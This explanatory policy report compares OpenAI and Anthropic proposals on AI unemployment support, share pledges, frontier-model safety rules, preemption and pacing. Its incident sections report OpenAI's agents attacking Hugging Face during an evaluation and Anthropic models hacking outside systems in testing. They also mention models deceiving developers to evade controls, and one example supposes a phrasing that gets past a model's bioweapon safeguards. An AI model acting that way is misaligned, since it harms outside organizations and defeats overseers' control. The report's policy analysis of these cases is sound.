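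A trigger can fire sooner if it measures the change in unemployment instead of its level. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending people money automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. In the bookkeeper's case, that would happen in the second month. But the same rule gave a false alarm in 2024, when unemployment rose a little and no recession followed. A legislature has to weigh the risk of wasting money on a false alarm against the risk of leaving people without an income because the trigger fires late.

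### Above historical peaks

Anthropic reserves its largest changes for unemployment "exceeding historical peaks", but doesn't say which peak it means. The US rate reached roughly 25 percent in 1933, 10.8 percent in 1982 and 14.8 percent in April 2020, the highest monthly rate since the Second World War. Amodei's worst forecast, 20 percent, is above the postwar peak but below the Depression peak, so it isn't clear whether unemployment at that level would trigger these measures.

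Once started, unemployment benefits would last longer as conditions got worse and would gradually move toward the same amount for everybody. Ordinary benefits depend on past wages, so a former lawyer receives more than a former cashier. Anthropic thinks this becomes hard to defend once people have been out of work for years, and paying everyone the same amount would also make it easier to move to something like a basic income.

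Anthropic warns that some measures that would help in a temporary shock could do harm if the job losses are permanent, because they would tie income to employment when society might need to loosen that connection. It expects some of them to be phased out. Unemployment could reach 10 percent in either case, so governments would have to judge from other signs, such as whether wages and labor's share of national income recover.

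How to fund this support depends on the same judgment. Borrowing is the standard way to support people through a recession, but permanent support needs permanent revenue. If job losses coincided with inflation or a fiscal crisis, Anthropic would favor measures that need no new public spending, such as requiring private insurance.

In his June essay, Amodei worries about an economy stuck on a setting of "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". Governments have usually hesitated to redistribute income because taxes can slow growth. If AI makes growth plentiful, he argues, they should readily accept some inefficiency to keep people in work, and the growth itself should create the tax base for shared prosperity. Whether it would create enough depends on who receives support. Some rough arithmetic, with $20,000 a year for each unemployed person:

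a basic income of $1,000 a month: 250 million adults × $12,000 = $3 trillion a year

support for 20 percent of the labor force: 34 million people × $20,000 = $680 billion a year

If a $33 trillion economy grew by 10 percent a year, as in Amodei's scenario, its output would rise by $3.3 trillion in the first year. The federal government collects about 17 percent of national output, so its revenue would rise by roughly $560 billion. At that pace, the new revenue would cover support for the unemployed in the second year and a basic income in the fifth, if Congress spent it on nothing else. Reaching those amounts would take longer if income shifted from wages to profits, which the United States taxes more lightly.

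### The share pledges of October 2026

A few weeks before its shares began trading, Anthropic promised to give some of them away without waiting for a law. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*, 5 percent of the company's shares would go into a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund would receive another 2 percent, at the board's discretion, for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a baseline that Anthropic had not disclosed. Anthropic advertised the growing stake as a feature of the fund, but how much it grows depends on what "every 50 percent" means. If the company's value rose tenfold:

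each step equals half of the baseline: 5 + (18 × 2) = 41 percent of the shares

each step is half as high again as the one before: 5 + (5 × 2) = 15 percent of the shares

The board could also decide to add nothing.

The pledge needs stockholders' approval, and the fund would be a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic. Such a company can pay individuals directly in a way that a charity could not, according to Boston 25 News. But it has to disclose less, and it is exempt from the rule that a private foundation must distribute at least 5 percent of its endowment. Anthropic gives up some tax benefits in return, since it can claim a deduction only when the shares move to a public charity. Anthropic has also ruled out spending the money on lobbying or political donations.

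The AI researcher Gary Marcus accused Anthropic of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control". Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said more mildly that the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". Both criticisms are fair as long as nobody outside the company knows who will run the fund or who will benefit. Anthropic has promised details on governance and a public report on its progress, which could address Mittendorf's criticism but would not address Marcus's unless the company also gave up some control.

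Anthropic counts about 20 percent of its shares as dedicated to the public good, including those covered by the founders' promise to donate 80 percent of their equity and by a program that matches employees' donations. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that the founders hold about 10 percent of the company. Their promise would therefore account for about 8 of the 20 percentage points.

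Anthropic has also started Claude Corps, which appears to be the fellowship program it announced in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the company will pay the fellows and give at least 400 host organizations $10,000 each, along with free Claude credits. The grants come to at least $4 million. The credits will help the hosts and also introduce them to Anthropic's product.

OpenAI already had a much larger charitable stake because a nonprofit controls the company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) valued the OpenAI Foundation's shares at about $130 billion and announced an initial $25 billion commitment. That money is for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, which are worthwhile aims but don't replace laid-off workers' wages.

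Elon Musk advised Anthropic to give its shares directly to the public, and the next day he pledged one share of his company SpaceX to "every kid in America", according to the Associated Press's *Musk pledges a share of his SpaceX company* (2026). The gift would be worth about $10.7 billion, based on about 73 million children and a share price of $146, as The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) reports. Musk did not explain how he would deliver the shares, though existing children's accounts might be one way. His plan would give families more control over the money than Anthropic's would, but every child would get the same amount, regardless of the family's wealth or whether a parent had been laid off.

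### How far would 5 percent go?

The pledge can be valued at Anthropic's share price on November 19, its first day of trading. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.3 trillion based on its outstanding shares. There are about 340 million Americans, and a rise in unemployment from 5 to 10 percent would add about 8.5 million unemployed people. This calculation assumes each of them would receive $20,000 a year, or about $385 a week, which is in the range of ordinary state unemployment benefits.

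5 percent × $1.3 trillion = $65 billion

$65 billion ÷ 340 million ≈ $190 for each American, once

8.5 million × $20,000 = $170 billion a year

The whole gift would support the additional unemployed for about four and a half months. Including stock options and similar securities brings the company's value to $1.8 trillion. Five percent of that is $90 billion, enough for a little over six months.

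A permanent fund would spend only its returns. At 4 percent a year, $65 billion yields $2.6 billion, or about $8 for each American. To produce $170 billion every year, the fund would need $4.25 trillion, equal to a 5 percent stake in companies worth $85 trillion. In his 2021 essay, Altman assumed that all US companies would be worth a total of $100 trillion after a decade of growth. A wealth fund could therefore cover this cost if most of the corporate sector contributed, or if companies gave up shares every year as Altman proposed, but a single gift from one or two AI developers would not be enough.

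Amodei's token tax would raise even less at the current size of the industry. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). A 3% tax on that would raise $2.4 billion, enough to support the additional unemployed for about five days.

These figures combine today's share price with a future level of unemployment. If AI put 8.5 million people out of work, its developers would probably be worth far more than they are now, which is the reason for giving shares instead of cash. But the developers might not keep the profits. If they compete on price, most of the gain will go to the businesses that use AI and to their customers. The Paypers notes that OpenAI has already reduced prices on its cheaper models. If that happens, AI could eliminate many jobs without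 making a 5 percent stake in Anthropic worth enough to replace the lost wages, and governments would have to tax the businesses that gained.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google and Microsoft have both put money into training. Google started a $75 million fund in 2024 to teach AI skills to a million Americans, and Microsoft promised schools and nonprofits $4 billion in cash and technology over five years in 2025. These are company programs rather than proposals for what lawmakers should do if unemployment reaches 10 percent.

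Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects part of the premise. In a 2025 essay, "Personal Superintelligence", he criticized others in the industry who want AI to do all valuable work and people to live on handouts from its output. He would rather give everyone a personal AI to pursue their own goals. That principle is appealing, but a laid-off bookkeeper would still need an income while she worked out how to use even an excellent AI.

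### Objections from the left and the right

Salvaggio calls OpenAI's April paper a "policymercial" for a company preparing to sell shares, and the timing fits that charge. But proposing higher taxes on capital gains and corporate profits is an odd way to attract future shareholders, who would have to pay them. Salvaggio could answer that investors won't mind a tax they never expect Congress to pass. The charge is therefore strongest against the proposals that lack rates or dates, and OpenAI could weaken it by adding some.

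OpenAI's next major statement did not supply them, at least on taxing companies. Lehane's *Special Edition* (2026), published the day after the midterm elections, compares the 2028 presidential race to that of 1932 and asks candidates for a new social contract. His economic suggestions include tax incentives for training, easier access to capital for entrepreneurs, and new forms of employee ownership and profit-sharing, according to Key4biz's *Vittoria dei Democratici e rivolta contro i data center, OpenAI cambia registro*. These would cost OpenAI less than a higher corporate tax.

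Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that Lehane's proposals would not oblige companies to share their gains with workers or pay for the jobs they eliminate. According to Jolyen's *OpenAI Executive Proposes AI Policy Agenda Ahead of 2028 U.S. Election*, she suggests corporate tax reform, incentives for keeping human workers, and limits on excessive market power. OpenAI's April paper had already discussed corporate taxes, and Anthropic's framework includes retention incentives, so she and the companies favor more similar policies than the argument suggests, but they differ on whether the companies should have a choice. Limits on market power would go further than either company's profit-sharing ideas because they would aim to shrink the largest profits themselves.

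Free-market critics object to redistribution itself. They argue that investors build data centers because they expect to keep most of the profit, so higher taxes on capital may lead to less AI, slower growth and eventually less to share. Economists who have studied taxes on automation take this risk seriously but don't conclude that the tax should be zero. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning estimated that the best tax on robots would be between 1 and 3.7 percent. Amodei's 3 percent token tax is within that range, though they studied industrial robots and he would tax revenue. Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles found that a government should tax robots while workers who can no longer change occupation are still in the labor force, and stop once those workers have retired. These results support a small tax to slow the change and help the people it harms, but not one large enough to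 pay for a basic income.

Public ownership also has critics, because a government that owns AI shares has a reason to protect their price. If a safety rule delayed a model and cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, a public fund with 5 percent of the company would lose $6.5 billion. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply from the left that critics of government stakes in companies overlook the "civic dividends". Governments already regulate companies even though they lose tax revenue when profits fall, but a dividend would make the loss visible to every voter who received a smaller check. Norway reduces this conflict of interest by investing its oil fund only abroad. An American fund built from donated shares in American AI companies could do the same only by selling those shares.

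## What do the companies propose for the safety of frontier models?

In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published competing plans, eight days apart, for deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's blueprint and Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would both require frontier developers by law to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results, submit to outside checks, report serious incidents, guard against theft and protect whistleblowers.

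OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what should happen when a model fails a safety test. OpenAI wants a federal agency to test the most capable models but not to stop their release. Anthropic wants the government to have some way to block or deter unsafe models.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Large frontier developers and the most capable models, with no thresholds | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research |
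| Risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; misalignment and loss of control; recursive self-improvement | Biological weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; automated research that worsens the other three |
| Who tests | The developer, then CAISI before public release, plus periodic outside assessments | The developer, with regular reviews by at least one independent evaluator |
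| What developers publish | A safety framework and transparency reports, on no set schedule; CAISI's findings and their response | A safety framework; a system card with each significant new model; a risk report at least every six months |
| Incident reports | For deployed models, with no deadline | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Audits | Yearly, by an independent third party | Yearly self-certification, plus the evaluator's published review |
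| If a model looks dangerous | CAISI recommends changes and the developer decides | Options include fines, bans on further releases and limits on models already in use |
| Liability | Accountability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbor | Penalties that grow with global revenue; following federal rules gives no immunity under state law |
| State laws | Federal law displaces state laws on the same frontier risks | Preemption only after a strong federal law, and only for the functions it covers |

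Neither plan is fully concrete. OpenAI's names an administrator, CAISI, but gives almost no numbers. Anthropic's gives thresholds and deadlines but refers to the administrator only as "the Agency".

### Which developers and which risks

Anthropic's figure of 10²⁵ is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A modern AI chip manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so a developer with 10,000 chips would reach the threshold in about a month:

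10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The European Union's AI Act presumes that models above the same threshold pose a systemic risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, sets its threshold ten times higher. Anthropic's additional test of revenue or spending would exempt universities and most startups. It would also exempt a company with $400 million in AI revenue and $900 million in research spending, even if its model was as dangerous as Anthropic's. Anthropic recognizes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

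OpenAI leaves it to others to decide which models are capable enough to need a test, though it wants the law to avoid locking in today's industry structure. Khan replies that audits and tests would impose a cost on a startup that grows into a frontier developer. Nobody can know how large that cost would be until someone sets the threshold and decides who pays.

The companies' lists of risks mostly overlap, although Anthropic's leaves out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI thinks recursive self-improvement may become the defining safety problem of the coming decade, while Anthropic covers automated research because it could speed up the other dangers. Anthropic recommends defining a catastrophic risk roughly as SB 53 does, which sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

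### What outsiders would learn

Under both plans, developers would write their own safety frameworks explaining how they test for dangers and decide whether to release a model. OpenAI wants an auditor to check each year whether the developer has followed its framework and met its other legal duties. Khan points out that the audit would not show whether the developer's public reports were complete. Developers could also redact trade secrets, security details and proprietary information, categories she considers broad enough to cover almost anything.

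Anthropic's evaluator would have more access to information than OpenAI's auditor. It would read the unredacted risk report, get access to the developer's most capable models and question the company about them. It would then publish a review of whether the redactions were appropriate and whether it agreed about the level of risk. Suppose a developer reports a "low" risk that its model will help someone make a biological weapon, and redacts the test behind that claim. OpenAI's auditor might confirm that the developer ran the test its framework required, while Anthropic's evaluator could publish its opinion that the result doesn't justify a "low" rating.

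The developer would hire the auditor or evaluator in either case, which gives it a reason to look for a lenient one. Anthropic suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, or that the industry could pay them from a common fund. But Congress could adopt the rest of the framework without either option.

Khan asks why the government shouldn't do the work itself. The federal government relies on private assessors to vet cloud computing services because there are too many for officials to check, but there are only about five frontier developers. Anthropic agrees that, ideally, a government agency would be able to do the evaluator's job. OpenAI would have CAISI test models before release but use private organizations for periodic assessments, because it wants several sources of expertise.

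### Would the July attack have counted as an incident?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a month after the companies published their plans. The attack is a useful test of the companies' reporting rules. OpenAI's rule covered incidents "involving deployed models", so it might not have applied to this attack, which happened during an evaluation.

Anthropic's definition covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and malicious changes to them. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls. The attack killed nobody and presumably did much less than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's rule might not have covered the attack either, unless the agents' behavior toward OpenAI met the test for deception. Anthropic has had similar trouble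 with its own models, and in September it disclosed the fourth case of one hacking an outside system during testing, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

OpenAI has since proposed a rule that fits such cases better. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) proposed requiring developers to notify victims promptly in writing when a model in development or evaluation gets past another organization's security without permission and materially affects its systems or confidential data. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face.

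Agreeing on a definition can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure in 2022, and Khan notes that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition four years later. She also points out that developers who publish a model's weights can't see what other people do with it, so a reporting duty would miss most incidents with open models.

### Should anyone be able to stop a release?

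OpenAI wants CAISI to recommend changes to a model, "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy it, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and explain its response. An agency with the power to block models can use it for bad reasons, such as a quarrel between the company and the president. A slow agency could also keep useful models from hospitals or people who defend computer networks.

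Khan accepts that avoiding a single government censor is a legitimate aim. But she thinks OpenAI's "mandatory" test is close to advisory, because a developer that disagrees with the result can release the model anyway. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits may be enough to restrain a company whose model might give faulty advice, but they are a poor defense against an engineered virus, because awarding damages can't undo an epidemic.

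Amodei compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed. He wants regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with technical tests and the power to block or reverse releases. In 2023 and 2024 he thought binding rules were premature, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take and a law might have created paperwork while missing the real risks. He now thinks the risks are clearly here, and his main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how much frontier AI could threaten cybersecurity.

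The White House had considered something similar. In May 2026 its economic adviser Kevin Hassett compared a possible clearance process for frontier models to the review of new drugs, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. A few weeks later President Trump signed an executive order that made the reviews voluntary, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026).

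Aviation also shows how a regulator with strong powers can fail. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed within five months, killing 346 people, before the FAA grounded the rest in March 2019. Grounding them may well have prevented a third crash, but it didn't make up for the FAA's earlier heavy reliance on Boeing. An AI regulator would probably depend on developers even more, since few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model. It also couldn't recall a dangerous model, as the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, once the weights were on thousands of private computers.

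Anthropic's framework is milder than Amodei's comparison to aviation suggests. An airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. Anthropic's framework would require developers to use an outside evaluator regularly and, when they release a significant new model, to publish a system card describing its abilities and test results. But it doesn't clearly require the evaluator to examine each model before release.

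The agency could act if it found one of these violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluations.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed, posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrected the problem. In extreme cases it could seek limits on models already in use.

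Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency. Congress could make it go to court for each remedy. In emergencies, the agency could issue temporary orders, which would lapse unless a judge upheld them. Congress could also allow the agency to act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. Finally, it could require equal treatment for equally capable models and give developers a fast appeal.

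Legislators could combine these options as they liked and start with a lighter version. This makes it hard to say how strong Anthropic's proposal is. A law that only allowed fines would fit the framework, and so would one that let officials pull a model from the market within days.

### One model under both plans

Suppose a developer with $5 billion in AI revenue finishes training a model on March 1 and wants to release it on May 1. In the developer's own tests, the model can help a trained biologist with a difficult step in making a dangerous virus, but its safeguards block nearly all such requests.

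Under OpenAI's plan, the developer explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and gives the model to CAISI. In April CAISI finds a way of phrasing requests that gets past the safeguards, and recommends a fix that would take six weeks. The developer can wait for the fix, or it can release the model on May 1, publish CAISI's finding and explain why it isn't worried. If somebody uses the model to make the virus in June, victims may be able to sue.

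OpenAI's plan can also fail when every developer means to follow CAISI's advice. If CAISI misses its legal deadline, developers may release their models without penalty. Suppose CAISI can test two models at a time, each test takes 30 days, and the deadline is 60 days. If five developers submit models on the same day:

first and second models: tests finished on day 30

third and fourth models: tests finished on day 60

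fifth model: test finished on day 90, but the developer may release it after day 60

Khan points out that the rule is therefore weakest when the agency is busiest. She would either match CAISI's funding to its workload or give it a limited extension, which would need to last 30 days in this case. She estimates that the House's draft AI law implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. She thinks expert staff would be harder to pay for than computing power, because CAISI has to compete with the companies' salaries.

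OpenAI would also make the test compulsory only once CAISI had enough expertise. Until then, the developer could release its model without any government test. It could start using the model inside the company on March 1, because the test comes before public release. OpenAI wants outside assessors to examine powerful internal models periodically, but they might not examine this one for months.

Under Anthropic's plan, the developer runs its own tests on the model and releases it on May 1 with a system card. If the developer's last risk report came out in January, the next is due in July. An evaluator reviewing that report might discover the weakness in August, three months after the release. If the evaluator calls the risk significant, the agency can ask a court to restrict the model.

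The evaluator might rate the same weakness as a moderate risk. If Congress had forbidden the agency to act on its own assessment, the agency would have no grounds to step in, even if its biologists were alarmed. A developer with a lenient evaluator would be fairly safe from regulatory action, which is why Anthropic's optional measures against evaluator shopping matter so much.

Only OpenAI's plan would require the government to test a model before release, and only Anthropic's would let the government act on a bad result. A legislature could adopt both, and a weakness like the one CAISI found in April would then delay the release until the developer fixed it.

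### If a dangerous model gets out anyway

Both companies want governments to prepare for attacks that rules on model releases would not prevent, because thieves can steal a model and foreign developers may ignore American law. Anthropic devotes much of its framework to this. It wants companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences, governments to stockpile reusable respirators for essential workers, and disease surveillance to be able to detect new pathogens.

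On cyberattacks, Anthropic wants public agencies to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as they do now, each in under seven days. This is one of the few targets in either document that an outsider could check.

OpenAI's resilience plan is less detailed. Its goal is for defensive abilities to grow faster than offensive ones, but Khan says this goal has no metric. She is more positive about its proposal that federal agencies stop using frontier models that have not passed a recognized safety evaluation, because the government controls what it buys and would need no new authority. However, that rule can't work until a recognized evaluation exists.

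### Tests that nobody can run yet

Much of OpenAI's plan has the same problem. Khan reads it as a sequence of steps with the early ones missing. There is no agreed measure of loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and even the methods for testing weapons-related abilities are unsettled.

The blueprint also doesn't define "severe risk", although the term affects which tests developers must run, which whistleblowers the law protects and who pays for harm. If a company fired an engineer for reporting that a model tried to copy itself to another computer, she might have to persuade a judge that this was a severe risk, and the company's lawyers could argue just as plausibly that it wasn't.

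Khan planned to examine Anthropic's framework next, and it has some gaps similar to those she questioned in OpenAI's plan. Anthropic describes catastrophic harm more precisely than OpenAI does, but leaves "significant risk" open to argument. Evaluators would also have to judge loss of control and automated research without agreed measures. Anthropic admits that a mature evaluation industry doesn't exist, yet it would give developers only six months after the law passes to engage a qualified evaluator. Five developers could probably find evaluators in that time, but they would compete with one another and with CAISI for the same few experts.

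These gaps are a reason to enact some rules before others. Khan considers publication requirements the part of OpenAI's plan that is most ready to enact, because legislators can use California's law and the companies' existing reports as templates. Financial law also has well-tested rules for whistleblower protection that they could copy. Legislators could adopt both while researchers work on the measurements.

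### When would state laws give way?

OpenAI wants Congress to build on what SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have in common, and then to preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. It calls this "reverse federalism" because the states write the rules first. One set of rules would be cheaper to follow than many, and federal agencies, unlike states, have classified intelligence about weapons. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned states against "mission creep" into national security and highly technical reviews.

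Khan's main worry is that Congress could preempt state laws before the federal rules work. A bill can displace state law as soon as it takes effect, while CAISI may need years to develop its tests. If that happened, California would lose the definitions and penalties in SB 53, which is already in force, before it had a working replacement. OpenAI says the federal framework should be in place before preemption, but a framework can be enacted long before anyone can carry it out.

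Anthropic would allow federal law to preempt state law only if Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in Anthropic's framework. Even then, federal law would displace state rules only on specific matters, such as the testing of covered models, and courts would resolve ambiguities in favor of the states. People could still sue a developer under state law even if it had followed every federal rule.

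These conditions protect states much better than OpenAI's do, but they too depend on what Congress enacts, so a gap in oversight could still open while the new agency hired its staff. Congress could prevent this by, for example, keeping state laws in force until CAISI had completed its first five evaluations on time.

### OpenAI's September call

On September 9, a week after releasing its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before adjourning in December. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* describes this as a reversal for a company that had resisted regulation. The change from the June blueprint was smaller, since the blueprint had already asked for compulsory tests and audits. Besides the duty to notify hacking victims, Lehane added a requirement to monitor models for misaligned behavior, meaning behavior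 that goes against what people intended. He also endorsed four California bills, including some that OpenAI had earlier declined to support.

Lehane referred Congress to the blueprint for details and did not ask for a power to block releases. He wanted governments to set common standards for when development should slow or stop, but did not say who would enforce them.

The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) lists a compulsory "alignment-evaluation gate" before deployment among OpenAI's requests to Congress. According to Lehane's post, however, OpenAI introduced the gate for itself, and Astra had to pass it before wider use inside the company. A legal requirement would have been a major addition, because it would cover models that a developer uses internally for months before selling them.

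The Next Web also objects that well-resourced developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, so a law would mainly burden smaller companies. NDTV reports a similar complaint from critics close to the White House. But OpenAI wants the rules to apply only to a handful of well-resourced laboratories, and Anthropic's thresholds would exempt small companies too. The objection is stronger for a company about to cross the threshold.

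A law could be useful even if OpenAI already follows the rules it proposes, because companies would find it harder to abandon those rules when a competitor gets ahead.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Back in May 2023, Microsoft proposed that the government license the most capable models, which goes further than OpenAI's blueprint. It also wanted "safety brakes" in AI systems that control infrastructure such as electrical grids. In March 2025, Google asked the White House to support federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, offered his own ideas in July 2026, which Lehane welcomed as thoughtful.

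The positions of Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are easier to judge from their reactions to rules that others wrote. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, while Google and Microsoft signed the whole code.

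### What Congress has taken up

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4, shares many features with both companies' plans. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to report critical incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people were in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Neither company proposed a faster deadline for emergencies. Private organizations certified by CAISI would audit developers every six months, twice as often as OpenAI proposed.

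On the power to stop a release, the draft is closer to OpenAI's plan. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026) describes civil penalties and injunctions for developers that fail to comply. A court could therefore order a developer to publish a missing safety plan, but a developer that followed every procedure could apparently still release a dangerous model.

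The draft would also preempt, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people use them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft would not meet Anthropic's standard for preemption, since it seems to lack a way to block unsafe models. Preemption has also been hard to pass. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill.

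Obernolte and Trahan then split their draft, which would otherwise have gone to as many as eight committees. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven bills carrying most of the package cleared the House Science Committee in July. The safety rules went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23. It would require developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and possibly a floor vote on a combined bill in December.

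Senate negotiators have moved closer to Anthropic's position. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, a power Anthropic wants it to have. The draft would also override state AI laws, as OpenAI wants.

Congress and the White House also have to decide which agency would do the testing. Trump's June order put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks, while OpenAI prefers civilian scientists at CAISI, as SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) explains. The NSA knows more about cyberattacks and routinely handles classified material, but a civilian agency could publish more of its findings.

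The November midterms gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers were a major factor in their vote, but they consider it still unclear what form any legislation would take. Some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees. Bills that haven't passed by early January expire with the old Congress, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to reintroduce it unless it passes in December.

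## Who would set the pace of AI development?

Testing models before release would still let developers build more capable ones as fast as they can. Pacing would limit that speed, and it is the policy for which company proposals are hardest to justify. A developer that suggests how fast to develop AI is also suggesting how much time everyone else gets to prepare. Congress can later correct a tax rate that a developer suggested, but it cannot restore preparation time lost because development moved too fast.

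The companies have interests both for and against a slowdown. It would delay revenue, but if it preserved the companies' current ranking, it would protect the leader. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, then points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race.

### The employees' letter

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of several frontier developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatures that day, including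 Amodei's. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reported 1,224 signatures by the next day and endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted help building the means to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for a pause. Building those means would still leave open who decides when a slowdown is necessary.

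Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the companies might want a government involved. All of them may be safer if they all slow down, but Anthropic argued in June that a company that slows down alone cedes the market. Altman, rattled by the Hugging Face attack, told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to adapt.

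### Amodei's three steps and the replies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in a similar way.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
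3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step by itself. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can now learn what can go wrong from current models, so he expects an extra year or two of research would greatly reduce the risk.

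Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) defends a position like Musk's by comparing AI developers to drug companies, which keep inventing compounds, some of them dangerous, while regulators decide which ones can be sold. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because US drug companies need permission before they test a new compound on people, so regulation starts well before a drug is sold. AI developers can also use an unreleased model to help build its successor, which drug companies can't do with an experimental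 drug. Delaying the release would not slow that work, and it would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during an evaluation.

President Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he called the appeals for a slowdown a "conspiracy". China's response was also hostile. Its state newspaper Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, and his support for chip export controls did nothing to remove that suspicion.

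### What the White House Accord requires

Two and a half weeks after the essay, on September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the text, under which each company agrees to:

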